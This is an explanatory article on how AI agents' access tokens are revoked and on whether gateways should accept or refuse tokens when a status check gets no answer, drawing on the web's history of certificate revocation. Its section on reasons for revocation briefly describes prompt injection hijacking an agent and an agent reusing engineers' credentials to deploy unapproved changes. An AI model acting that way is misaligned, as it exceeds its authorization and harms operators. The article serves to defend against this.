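# Fail hard or fail soft: what to do when an AI agent's permissions cannot be checked for revocation

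## The problem and its terms

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may read files, query databases, send messages, pay invoices or install software. The agent needs permission from each tool's owner. That permission is normally a credential, a string of characters or a signed document that the agent presents with each request. Whoever grants a credential can usually withdraw it before it expires, which is called revocation.

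Revoking an agent's permissions works only if the revocation reaches the component that accepts or refuses the agent's requests. That component often has to query another service to check for a revocation, and sometimes the service does not answer. The system can then refuse the request (fail hard) or allow it (fail soft). Web browsers faced the same choice with website certificates and mostly allowed the connection. The stakes are often higher with agents, because a single request can move money or replace the software that a company runs on.

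### How an agent gets permission

The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that a service gives to its customers' programs. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other software.) *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes long-lived keys as often the fastest way to get an agent running, but a bad one. A key gives broad access to a service, anyone who obtains it can use it, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs. A static key also does not expire on its own, so somebody has to revoke it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, rates the revocation of such keys as "manual, irregular".

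The main alternative comes from OAuth, a standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the earlier practice, in which people gave an outside program their password. This gave the program far more access than it needed, and the only way to cut it off was to change the password, which cut off every other program too. Under OAuth, a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site logs in at a server that the site trusts. That server gives the printing service an access token, which carries stated permissions for a limited time, so she doesn't have to give the service her password.

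The server that grants the token is the issuer. The component that decides whether to accept it is the verifier, in this case the photo site. If both are the same machine, the verifier already has the revocation records. They can also be separate, with one issuer serving many verifiers. The problem arises when they are separate, because each verifier then needs a way to find out whether the issuer has revoked the token since granting it.

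How much a verifier can do alone depends on the token's form. Hardt allows a token either to be a bare identifier, which the verifier uses to look up the permissions, or to contain the permissions itself, along with the issuer's digital signature. If the lookup fails, a verifier with a bare identifier cannot tell what the agent may do unless it stored the details earlier. A verifier with a signed token can still confirm on its own that the issuer wrote it, that nobody has altered it and that it has not expired. But it cannot tell from the token whether it has been revoked, because the token is signed when it is issued and revocation does not change it. Fail soft is therefore practical mainly for signed tokens.

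Many issuers also give the agent a refresh token, which it can use to get a new access token when the old one expires. As Hardt specifies, the agent sends the refresh token only to the issuer, never to a tool, so an issuer that has revoked the agent's permission can decline the next renewal. Refresh tokens are more useful for long tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, documents how an agent's software can request them.

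The Model Context Protocol adopts OAuth's roles, with a protected tool server as the verifier and the agent's software as the client that presents the token. But it makes authorization optional, and it specifies that tool servers communicating through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment. Many agents can therefore run with only a stored key.

When an engineer gives an agent some of her own permissions, she delegates them. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. If an agent impersonates the engineer, the tool cannot distinguish it from her. An agent with delegated rights keeps its own identity, and the token can name both parties. Delegation therefore makes it much easier for the operator (the organisation that runs the agent) to revoke the agent's token without affecting the engineer's own access.

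An agent may in turn delegate to a second agent by exchanging its token for another, usually a narrower one. Jones and colleagues warn that the exchange creates no tight link between the two tokens, so revoking the original does not automatically revoke the new one. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends that a revocation anywhere in the chain invalidate every delegation below it. Each system has to build the mechanism for this.

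The same recommendations favour gateways. A gateway is a verifier that stands between an agent and its tools and handles every tool call. It checks the agent's credential, applies the operator's policy and forwards the request with only the permissions that the tool needs. This is convenient for revocation because one component can make the check for many tools, but if a check gets no answer, all of those tools can be affected. The Coalition for Secure AI wants the tools to check credentials too, rather than rely on the gateway alone.

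### Why people revoke credentials

Surapani and colleagues list the events that should trigger revocation of an agent's permissions, including a completed task, a cancelled workflow, a leaked credential, a change of model or prompt, an abnormal pattern of calls, and the discovery that someone has planted instructions in material the agent reads. Most of these involve a stolen credential, a misbehaving agent or a finished job, and the difference matters a good deal to the operator.

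A thief with a stolen token is an outsider with a reason to use it quickly. The thief also gains whenever the status check fails, and may be able to make it fail. The agent has done nothing wrong, and the operator can give it a fresh token and let it carry on.

A misbehaving agent still holds its own credential but does things that nobody authorized. One cause is prompt injection, in which a web page, email or document contains instructions that the model then follows. Another is the way agents pursue goals. NIST warns that they can try many paths to a goal and may pick up forgotten credentials along the way. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a failure scenario in which an agent reuses human engineers' credentials to change production settings and deploy unapproved changes. Issuing a fresh token would not help in these cases, because the operator wants the agent to stop.

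In the third, more routine case, the agent no longer needs its access because the engineer has closed the ticket, changed her mind or left the company. An action that is still allowed afterwards will often be redundant, but not always. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a queued message that goes out after someone has withdrawn approval for it, and a second agent that keeps working after the first has changed its plan.

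A verifier usually cannot tell whether a token is inactive because a job finished or because the token was stolen, so it cannot treat the first case leniently and the second strictly. This is true even when the status service is working, because under the standard method for checking OAuth tokens, the issuer is not supposed to disclose why a token is inactive.

### Four outcomes of a status check

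Verifiers query a status service to learn whether the issuer has revoked a credential. A query can have four outcomes: the credential is valid, the issuer has revoked it, the service has no record of it, or no usable answer arrives. Existing standards differ in how they separate these outcomes.

The fullest vocabulary comes from the web. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines how a browser or other program can query the status of a certificate, the signed document with which a website proves its identity. The protocol (OCSP) has three definitive replies, all signed: "good", "revoked" and "unknown". At a minimum, "good" means that no certificate with that serial number is currently revoked, but it does not guarantee that anyone ever issued the certificate. "Unknown" means that the service cannot determine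 the status, usually because it does not cover the issuer, and the program may then try another source.

OCSP also has error messages, such as "tryLater", which means the service is running but temporarily unable to respond. These messages are unsigned, so anyone able to tamper with the traffic could forge one. A careful verifier should treat them the same as no response.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a simpler exchange for access tokens. The verifier sends the token to the issuer's server, which replies with a field called "active" that is either true or false. "False" covers a token that is revoked, expired, unknown to the server or one that this verifier isn't allowed to ask about. An issuer that cannot determine a token's state without more information should also reply "false". Introspection therefore reports uncertainty as a refusal, whereas OCSP reports it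 as uncertainty and leaves the program to decide what to do next.

| Outcome | Certificate check (OCSP) | Access token check (introspection) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Signed "good" | "active" is true |
| Revoked | Signed "revoked" | "active" is false |
| Unknown to the service | Usually signed "unknown" | "active" is false |
| No answer | Silence, an unsigned error or an unusable reply | Silence, an HTTP error or an unusable reply |

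The choice between failing hard and failing soft belongs to the last row, where the verifier learns nothing about the credential. When a service answers "unknown", it is working, and the token is missing from records that should contain it. That is suspicious, so refusing the token is easy to defend. Failure to get an answer can have a mundane cause. Under Richer's specification, a verifier whose own login to the status service has lapsed gets an error for every token it asks about, even if the tokens are valid and the service is working.

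Standards have not settled what to do next. Santesson and colleagues write that a program "suspends acceptance" of a certificate until the response arrives, which, taken literally, means failing hard with no time limit. Software makers have allowed more flexibility. In a comment in the bug tracker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, a developer sorts the results into a clear "good", a clear "bad" and "anything else", which includes missing responses, bad signatures and "tryLater". Mozilla's security library lets the calling program choose how to treat this last group.

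### A 25-minute outage under each rule

Fail hard means refusing a credential when the verifier cannot find out whether it has been revoked, and fail soft means accepting it. Both rules apply only after the credential has passed the checks the verifier can do on its own, so the verifier refuses a forged or expired credential under either rule.

Suppose an engineer gives a software-maintenance agent a signed access token at 09:30. The token expires after 60 minutes, at 10:30, and the agent has no refresh token. The access token allows the agent to read a repository (the store of a program's source code), propose changes to the code, and deploy to production (install new code on the system customers use). Every call passes through a gateway, which checks the signature and expiry time itself, then queries the status service to see whether the token has been revoked. The gateway does not store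 the answers. From 09:55 to 10:20 it cannot reach the status service. At 10:00 the operator revokes the token, and the issuer records the revocation immediately.

If the gateway fails hard, it refuses every call from 09:55. For the first five minutes the refusals are mistaken, because the token is still valid. From 10:00 they are correct, though the gateway has no more information at 10:01 than it had at 09:59. When the status service comes back at 10:20, it reports the token as inactive and the gateway continues to refuse calls, so no call the agent makes after the revocation gets through.

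Something the agent attempted earlier might still take effect. If it submitted a deployment at 09:54, the installation may still be running at 10:00. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking a credential does not cancel a request already submitted, so the operator has to stop that deployment by other means. No rule for handling missing answers would help, because the gateway approved the call while the status service was still working.

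If the gateway fails soft, the agent works normally from 09:55 to 10:00, as it should. It then keeps working for another 20 minutes on a token that the operator has withdrawn. The harm depends on why the operator withdrew it. If the engineer had closed the ticket, the agent might propose a change that nobody needs, and somebody would discard it. If a planted instruction in a bug report had taken over the agent, it could deploy an attacker's code at 10:05, and that code would still be running after the gateway refused the agent at 10:20. If a thief had copied the token, they could download the whole repository, and revoking the token later would not undo the theft.

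The token's expiry limits how long the agent can keep using it after revocation. Even if the outage had lasted all day, the gateway would have refused the agent at 10:30, half an hour after the revocation. If the operator had revoked the token just after 09:30, the agent could have continued for almost the full hour. Under fail soft, this token's exposure window, the longest time someone can still use a credential after its revocation, is therefore 60 minutes.

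If the same outage happens on a morning when nobody revokes anything, a gateway that fails soft does no harm by letting the agent continue from 09:55 to 10:20, because the engineer still wants the work done. A gateway that fails hard blocks the agent for 25 of the token's 60 minutes. Ten minutes remain when the status service returns, and if the agent cannot finish in that time, the engineer must delegate again.

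The loss can be worse than a delay. If the agent deployed a faulty release at 09:50 and detects the fault at 09:58, it can't restore the previous version, because that is also a deployment and the gateway rejects it. Customers are left with the fault until 10:20 unless a person with separate access steps in. Every other agent that depends on the same gateway and status service is blocked too.

At 10:05 the gateway has the same evidence on both mornings: a properly signed token with 25 minutes left and no reply from the status service. It cannot tell the revoked token from the good one, so it must treat them the same way. Its rule can still take account of other things, such as what the agent is trying to do, and allow the agent to read the repository but not to deploy. Accepting the token may be reasonable when an outage is accidental, because an operator will seldom revoke a token during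 the few minutes when the status service happens to be down, but this reasoning fails if the person who stole the token is also blocking the check.

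## How browsers met the problem and moved away from it

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate for TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses. The certificate links a domain name to a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to issue certificates. Before signing, the authority confirms that the applicant controls the domain, for example by sending an email or looking for a particular page on the site. When a browser connects, the site shows that it holds the matching private key. This confirms that the browser has reached whoever controls the domain, though that person may still be dishonest.

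Certificates used to last for a year or more, and many still last for months. Someone who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless the certificate authority revokes it and browsers find out. This became urgent in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used server software that could leak private keys. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found that authorities had revoked more than 8% of all unexpired certificates by March 2015, compared with a little over 1% before Heartbleed.

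### Lists and live queries

The older way to publish revocations is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file listing the serial numbers of all unexpired certificates an authority has revoked. A browser downloads the list from the address in the website's certificate. It then verifies the authority's signature, confirms that the list is current and looks for the certificate's serial number.

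*Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes a revocation list from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that is the largest certificate authority. The list held 1,562 serial numbers, and its dates ran from 22 April to 1 May 2026. A browser that stored this list on the first day could miss new revocations for nine days while still following the format's rules.

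Revocation lists can also be large. Liu and colleagues downloaded 2,800 of them every day for six months. For the median certificate, the list was 51 KB, and the biggest list was 76 MB. To check one certificate, a browser has to download the whole list, including the records of other certificates, before it can show the page.

OCSP replaces the revocation list with a query about a single certificate. The browser reads the address of the authority's status server (the responder) from the certificate and sends it the certificate's serial number. The responder returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", along with the time of that information and usually a time by which newer information will be available. The browser verifies the signature and dates, then continues or ends the connection. The reply is usually under 1 KB.

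An OCSP answer can be out of date. APNIC explains that the responder generally takes its answer from the certificate authority's current revocation list, and a browser may reuse that answer until it expires, which is often days later. A stolen certificate can therefore keep working for days after its revocation, even if every query succeeds.

Live queries also slow browsing and compromise privacy. The authority learns which internet address is visiting which site and when. The queries normally travel unencrypted, so anyone on the network path can read or block them.

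### Why browsers accepted certificates without an answer

Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, explained the browser makers' reasoning on his blog, ImperialViolet, in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) and again after Heartbleed in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Every major browser generally failed soft at the time, and he thought they had little choice.

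Part of the reason was that some queries never reach the responder, and a browser that refused the connection each time would add random errors to everyday browsing. Captive portals, the login pages that hotels and airports show before they let a guest online, were a more stubborn problem. The login page is often secure, but the portal blocks all other traffic until the guest logs in, including the browser's query about the page's certificate. A browser that failed hard would not open the page, so the guest could not log in.

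Langley also worried about denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a server with traffic until it stops responding. If all browsers failed hard, an attacker could take down many websites by flooding one authority's responder. Authorities would have to pay for much stronger defences, and he was not sure they could afford to. Cloudflare, which delivers web content for other sites, wrote in *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* that if browsers failed hard, "an OCSP outage would be an Internet outage."

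Liu and colleagues disagreed and thought browsers should fail hard, because users would learn of the risk and customers would press authorities to run better services. They also pointed out that a content delivery network (servers in many places that hand out copies of other people's files) could handle the load, since status replies are easy to copy. Later experience supports them on this point. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt's status service handled more than 140,000 requests a second at its busiest in early 2025, and that only 15,000 of those reached its own servers. But the company that ran the delivery network had donated its use, and extra copies of a reply do not help a guest whose hotel blocks the query.

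Langley's better-known argument is that a check that tolerates missing answers gives almost no protection. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker must intercept traffic between the victim and the real site. Usually the attacker is close to the victim, for example running a fake Wi-Fi access point or working inside the victim's internet provider. The status query then also passes through the attacker, who can drop it. A government that controls the cables into a country can do the same to everyone there. Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because they work nearly all the time but fail during an attack.

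He then considered attackers who can intercept traffic to the site but not to the authority, for example by hijacking the domain name so that visitors go to their server. The query now gets through, but the attackers can save a "good" reply from before the revocation and present it with the certificate. That reply will be valid for days, usually longer than it takes someone to notice and correct the hijacking. They can also request new certificates, because they will pass an authority's test for control of the domain. The real owner can get each of these revoked, but the attackers can move on to another authority.

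Failing hard would not stop this second kind of attacker, because the browser receives a valid answer or sees a certificate that nobody has revoked yet. The case against failing soft therefore depends on the attacker near the victim, who needs the same control of the network to use the certificate as to block the check. Langley made an exception for signed programs, which an attacker can send by email without controlling the network.

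The checks also slowed ordinary browsing. In 2012 the median successful OCSP query took about 300 milliseconds and the mean was nearly a second. A blocked query can take longer, because the browser waits before giving up. text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) warns that when a company's network silently drops queries to a major certificate authority, connections from Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome and Edge, become very slow. Google decided that the protection was not worth the delay, and by 2014 Chrome had gone about two years without live checks for most certificates.

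### What researchers measured

Langley argued mostly from how networks work. Two large studies later measured what browsers did and how often responders failed.

To test browsers, Liu and colleagues created their own certificate authority, made their test machines trust it, and set up 244 test cases with different combinations of certificates and revocation information. In some cases the status was unavailable because the responder's name did not exist, or because the responder returned a "not found" error, did not reply, or replied "unknown". They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

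No browser passed every test, and no mobile browser checked for revocation. Chrome on the Mac checked only "extended validation" certificates, for which authorities investigate the owner more thoroughly. When the status of the website's own certificate was unavailable, only Internet Explorer 11 consistently refused the connection. Internet Explorer 10 prompted the user to decide. Chrome, Safari and Internet Explorer accepted certificates for which the responder returned the status "unknown".

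Some browsers, though, failed hard for one certificate in a chain and soft for the next. An authority usually signs a website's certificate with an intermediate certificate, which is itself signed with another, forming the chain. Safari, Internet Explorer and the newer version of Opera refused to connect if they could not download the revocation list covering the first intermediate. Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of this was policy and how much was due to bugs.

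In *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, Chung, Lok and colleagues tested the responders that answer revocation queries. From April to September 2018, they sent hourly requests about 14,634 certificates to 536 responders from six places around the world. On average, 1.7% of requests failed at the network level because of a missing domain name, a failed connection or an error code. Roughly another 2% of replies arrived but were unusable, almost all because they were malformed. Some responders returned an empty reply, the single character "0" or a web page's program code.

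The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. Its average failure rates by location range from 2.2% in Virginia to 5.7% in São Paulo, which cannot average out to 1.7%. "A few per cent" is probably as precise as the data allow. That would be a lot for a browser that fails hard. If a browser made 50 fresh queries a day and 1.7% of them failed, its user would lose access to a working site almost once a day, though stored replies would make this rarer.

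Failures also came in clusters. Chung and colleagues found that 36.8% of responders had at least one outage seen from at least one location, typically lasting a few hours. On 25 April 2018, the responders of Comodo, a large authority, were unreachable from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul for two hours. About 163,000 of the million most popular websites depended on them or on other responders that were down at the time. If browsers had failed hard, visitors in those places who had no stored reply could not have opened any of these sites, even though the sites were working.

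Other measurements found fewer failures. Chung and colleagues also examined 60 hours of logs from two locations of Akamai, a content delivery network that fetches status replies for many websites. Its servers contacted about 20 responders, and every request succeeded. Korzhitskii and Carlsson (2021), in *Revocation Statuses on the Internet*, made more than 207 million status requests about revoked certificates around and after their expiry, and only 0.04% timed out. Even so, among certificates from authorities other than Let's Encrypt, 13.98% had at least one timeout over about 100 days of regular checks. A verifier that checks often enough will eventually see a failure, even with a reliable service.

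### Stapling

With OCSP stapling, the website contacts the authority so that the browser doesn't have to. The web server requests the status of its own certificate, stores the signed reply, and sends it with the certificate whenever a browser connects. The website cannot forge the reply because it carries the authority's signature. The browser loses no time on a query, and the authority learns nothing about the visitor. Stapling also works behind a captive portal, if the portal staples a reply to its own certificate.

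Stapling alone, however, does not stop an attacker with a stolen certificate, who can simply leave out the reply. The browser cannot tell the attacker's site from an honest one that never turned stapling on. In 2018 only about 35% of popular sites whose certificates supported OCSP used stapling, so browsers could hardly refuse to connect to sites without it.

Must-Staple addressed this with a marker inside the certificate that requires browsers to refuse the certificate unless a valid status reply comes with it. An attacker cannot remove the marker without invalidating the certificate authority's signature. Each website could therefore choose to have browsers fail hard for its own certificate without affecting other sites.

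Must-Staple should also have coped well with outages. A status reply was typically valid for about a week, and most outages lasted hours. A server that fetched a new reply well before the old one expired would have days to try again, so Chung and colleagues did not think unreliable responders were a barrier to adoption.

The barriers were in browsers and web servers. When Chung and colleagues presented browsers with a Must-Staple certificate and no status reply, only Firefox refused it, on desktop computers and Android. All the others accepted it without even sending a query. Both of the popular web servers they tested handled stapling badly:

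- Nginx did not fetch a reply until the first visitor arrived, and sent that visitor nothing. A browser that obeyed the marker would refuse to connect.
- Apache made the first visitor wait while it fetched the reply. If a later attempt to renew the reply failed, it threw away the old one even if that was still valid. It also kept sending replies after they had expired.

Apache's behaviour turned a short outage at the authority into an outage of the website, which the stored reply should have prevented. Site owners who chose Must-Staple took on this risk, and it protected only those visitors who used Firefox. Chung and colleagues found Must-Staple in only 29,709 of nearly 113 million certificates, about 0.02%.

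Must-Staple certificates remained rare. Let's Encrypt, which had issued 97% of them, said in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that Must-Staple had not gained wide browser support and that popular web servers still implemented stapling in ways that risked serious downtime. It stopped issuing Must-Staple certificates in May 2025.

### Storing revocations in the browser

Browser makers had meanwhile found a way to avoid the query by having the browser store a list of revoked certificates before it connects. An attacker on the network then has no query to block.

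Google took this route first. Its servers download the authorities' revocation lists, select some of the entries and send this selection, called a CRLSet, to every copy of Chrome through the browser's update system. Langley acknowledged that an attacker could block the updates too, but they would have to do so continuously from the moment of the revocation, whereas blocking a live query takes only a few seconds during the attack.

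CRLSets are weak because they contain so few revoked certificates. Liu and colleagues compared them with the full lists and found that they included 41,105 of about 11.5 million revoked certificates, or 0.35%. Coverage was somewhat better for the thousand most popular domains, where 41 of 392 revoked certificates had appeared in a CRLSet. Google also removed many entries before the certificates expired, by a median of 187 days.

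Langley had hoped a small list would be good enough if it included only the revocations that mattered. Most revocations are administrative, for instance when a site replaces a certificate with no sign of theft, so he invited authorities to label the important ones, but they mostly did not. In 2014 he wrote that the list was neither complete nor large enough for mass revocations, though it let Google react quickly when an authority had been compromised.

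According to the Chromium Projects' *CRLSets*, the lists are still mainly a way for Chrome to block certificates quickly in emergencies, though they also include some other revocations. Chrome does not generally make live queries, although a company can turn on OCSP for its own machines. Chrome accepts a revoked certificate that is not on the list, which is the same result as a soft-fail check that gets no answer.

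Mozilla concluded that it could not make a partial list safe. Mozilla's *CRLite* notes that about half of all revocations come with no stated reason and that authorities use the reason codes ambiguously. Some of the revocations without a reason probably follow a theft that the owner did not want to make public. So Mozilla set out to give every browser all the revocations. This was difficult because the roughly 3,000 active lists total about 300 MB and change constantly.

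CRLite shrinks lists of revoked certificates with filters. A filter is a compact summary of a set that a program can use to test whether something belongs to the set. A filter of revoked certificates never misses a revoked certificate in the set, but it wrongly flags a small share of other certificates. Such a filter would be unacceptable on its own, because Firefox would block legitimate websites.

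Mozilla can remove the false alarms because it knows in advance almost every certificate that Firefox will encounter. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. Mozilla runs every unrevoked certificate in the logs through the first filter to find the false alarms, then builds a second filter to separate them from the revoked certificates. Firefox reports a certificate as revoked only if both filters mark it as revoked. The combined result is exact for the certificates that Mozilla used to build the filters.

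For a rough estimate of the space this saves, suppose there are a billion current certificates, of which 4 million are revoked. A good filter needs about 8 bits per entry to keep false alarms down to 1 in 256, so the first filter takes 32 million bits, or 4 MB. It wrongly flags about 3.9 million good certificates. The second filter separates these from the revoked ones, using about one bit for each of the 7.9 million certificates, which adds 1 MB. The total of 5 MB is about one-sixtieth the size of the original lists. Mozilla saves more by dividing the certificates into groups and giving each group its own filters, because some authorities revoke far more of their certificates than others.

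Firefox downloads a snapshot of about 4 MB every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours in between, for an average of 300 kB a day. The CRLSets of the time were 600 kB and held about 35,000 of the 4 million revocations, or 1%.

The change also sped up secure connections in Firefox. The median OCSP query had delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds. As the share of revocation checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, and in August 2025 it announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for domain-validated certificates, the ordinary kind, which show only that the holder controls the domain.

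Apple takes an approach in between, with devices that fail hard in a limited set of cases. According to Apple's *TLS security*, its devices periodically receive a list of revoked certificates that Apple compiles from the lists of all the authorities it trusts. If an authority has revoked too many certificates to list individually, the device may require an OCSP reply, and it then rejects the certificate if none arrives.

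It is hard to say how complete Apple's list is. In *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reports that Safari on a fresh macOS install opened a test site whose certificate had been revoked, while Chrome and Firefox usually blocked the site. An Apple engineer declined to explain why. The certificate authority had revoked the certificate an hour after issuing it, so this may be an unusual case.

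### Shorter lifetimes and the end of OCSP

The rules for certificate authorities changed along with the browsers. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on these rules, had required authorities to run OCSP responders. Its *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. An authority must publish an updated list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. With Firefox's 12-hour updates, a revocation should therefore reach most Firefox users within about a day and a half, plus the time Mozilla needs to process it.

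Let's Encrypt switched off its responders on 6 August 2025. Aas gives privacy as the main reason. The service did not record who visited which site, but it could have done so by accident or under a court order. It also used considerable resources every year, and revocation lists had made it unnecessary. Others are following more slowly. Google's certificate authority postponed shutting down its responders until 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

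The 2023 ballot also created a category of short-lived certificates that authorities do not have to revoke. These could last up to ten days at first, and up to seven if issued from 15 March 2026. A revocation list or OCSP reply could already remain valid for up to ten days, so a browser relying on a stored "good" reply might accept a stolen certificate for that long. Waiting for a short-lived certificate to expire is therefore no worse.

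Any website has been able to get such a certificate from Let's Encrypt since January 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says they last 160 hours, a little under seven days. They are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plans to make them the default. Let's Encrypt will also reduce the default lifetime of its other certificates from 90 days to 45, and Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* (2025) reports that the limit for all authorities will fall from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Langley had suggested this solution in 2014, writing that "revocation would take care of itself" if certificates lasted only days.

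### What each remedy depends on

None of these remedies needs an authority to answer while a visitor waits, but they have other requirements, some of which are hard to meet outside the web.

Short-lived certificates depend on renewal. A website that renews by hand could not keep up with a 160-hour lifetime, and even an automated one needs the certificate authority to be working when it renews. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates. mySites.guru (2026), a website-management company's blog, explains that existing certificates continued to work but renewals failed. Most sites renew a 90-day certificate after 60 days, which leaves a month to fix any problem. Renewing a 160-hour certificate at the same point would leave about 53 hours. That is enough time for an afternoon's outage to end, but an outage longer than 53 hours would take the site offline, just as failing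 hard would.

A pushed list makes users depend on the browser maker. Chrome's users rely on Google to choose the right 1% of revocations, through a process Google does not publish. Firefox's users do not have to trust Mozilla's selection, but they still need regular updates, because a browser that has been offline for a month has month-old revocation information.

CRLite also needs a nearly complete public record of certificates, because Mozilla could not otherwise find the false alarms. The web has one largely because browser makers insisted on it. Apple's devices, for example, reject certificates issued since October 2018 by the authorities built into Apple's system unless they appear in a public log. Certificates from a company's private authority are normally not in the logs, so CRLite does not cover them.

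Access tokens have no public log, and publishing one would reveal a good deal about who uses which service. But an issuer has a record of every token it has granted and revoked, and could use it to build the same kind of filter and send it to its verifiers. Mozilla does this on behalf of certificate authorities, but no outside organisation could do it for a token issuer.

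## Asking for a token's status: live queries and downloaded lists

A tool server or gateway that receives an agent's signed token has much the same options that browsers had with certificates. It can rely on the signature and expiry time alone, query the issuer about that token, or download a list that covers many tokens. Unlike a signed token, an API key carries no information, so the service has to look it up in its own records.

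### Signed tokens checked without a query

The simplest verifier checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether the issuer granted it for this service, without querying the issuer. It needs only a clock and a stored copy of the issuer's public key, so it keeps working during an outage at the issuer, but it can't detect a revocation. If a token lasts an hour and the operator revokes it at a random moment in that hour, the agent keeps its access for another 30 minutes on average and 60 at most.

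An agent can do a lot in that time. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes an alternative to status checks and compares it with ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens. In one experiment, five worker agents made continuous tool calls under a coordinating agent, and Deochake then shut down the coordinator. Over the next 44.7 seconds, the workers with OAuth tokens made 175 more calls. At that rate, they would make about 14,000 in an hour. The agents worked in a sandbox on tasks such as reading files and reviewing code, so the experiment shows how fast agents can act after a shutdown, but not how much harm they would do.

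### Introspection

In introspection, the verifier sends the token to the issuer and must prove its identity, because outsiders could otherwise use the service to test guessed tokens. The reply contains an "active" field and may also include the token's permissions, its expiry time, the person who granted it and the software that received it. Richer requires the issuer to make every check that applies, including whether the token has expired or been revoked, whether its signature is valid and whether this verifier may accept it. Introspection therefore works for bare identifiers as well as signed tokens.

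The reply is unsigned. The verifier trusts it because it arrives over an encrypted connection from a server whose certificate the verifier has checked. An introspection reply is therefore harder to share than an OCSP reply, which is signed and can come from anyone. Let's Encrypt could let a content delivery network answer most of its OCSP queries, but an issuer that offers introspection has to answer the queries itself.

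The load can be heavy if the verifier makes a query before every tool call. The five workers in Deochake's experiment averaged just under 0.8 calls a second each, so a thousand similar agents would generate about 780 queries a second. Richer allows verifiers to store and reuse replies. If each agent had one token and a single gateway stored replies for a minute, the load would fall to about 17 queries a second.

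A stored reply is wrong if the operator has since revoked the token. Richer advises designers to base the storage time on how sensitive the resource is and how likely a revocation is, and suggests that highly sensitive systems store nothing. His only firm limit is that a verifier must not keep a reply past the token's expiry time as stated in the reply. But the issuer may leave the expiry time out, and then the specification puts no limit on storage.

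The specification does not cover timeouts or server failures either, so the verifier's designer has to decide how long to wait, whether to try again, and what to do with the agent's call if no answer comes. A gateway that receives 100 calls a second and waits ten seconds for each missing answer will soon be holding 1,000 unfinished calls, so a short timeout makes sense whether the gateway then fails hard or soft.

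### How stored answers carry a verifier through an outage

Suppose a gateway stores each reply for ten minutes and makes a new query only when the old reply expires. If the status service goes down at 09:55, the last reply could have arrived at any time between 09:45 and 09:55. The gateway can therefore continue for between zero and ten minutes, five on average, so an operator cannot count on the stored reply to cover even a one-minute outage.

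A gateway with two time limits does better. It could make a new query every minute but, if that query fails, keep using the old reply until it is ten minutes old. When an outage begins, the reply for any agent in regular use is at most a minute old, so it will last at least nine more minutes. A revocation takes effect within a minute while the service is working, but can take up to ten minutes during an outage.

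The table below applies this to a 60-minute token, assuming that the agent makes calls constantly and that a gateway using introspection refuses the agent once the stored reply is too old.

| New query after | Reply kept for at most | Outage always covered | Longest exposure, service working | Longest exposure, service down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | Not stored | None | None | None |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | None | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
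| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 29 minutes | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Never (local check only) | No reply needed | Any, until the token expires | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

In the earlier example, the status service was unreachable from 09:55 to 10:20 and the operator revoked the agent's token at 10:00. A gateway that queries the service every minute and keeps each reply for five minutes would let the agent work until some time between 09:59 and 10:00, then refuse it, so the agent would get no access after the revocation. But the gateway would have blocked the agent for about 20 minutes even if nobody had revoked the token.

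With a 30-minute storage limit, the same gateway would let the agent keep working throughout the outage, including the 20 minutes after the revocation, as happened under fail soft. Even if an operator has set the gateway to fail hard, that setting has no effect until the stored reply expires, so it never applies in an outage that ends before then.

Stored replies also help only with tokens the gateway has already checked, which is a problem when agents start other agents. Deochake describes a coding assistant that launches 50 sub-agents, each with its own credential. If the status service failed just before the launch and the issuer was still granting tokens, a gateway that fails hard would refuse all 50 while letting older agents continue.

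### Status lists for tokens

A downloaded list can cover tokens that the verifier has never seen. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has developed a format for such lists. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) gives access tokens as one example of the format's use.

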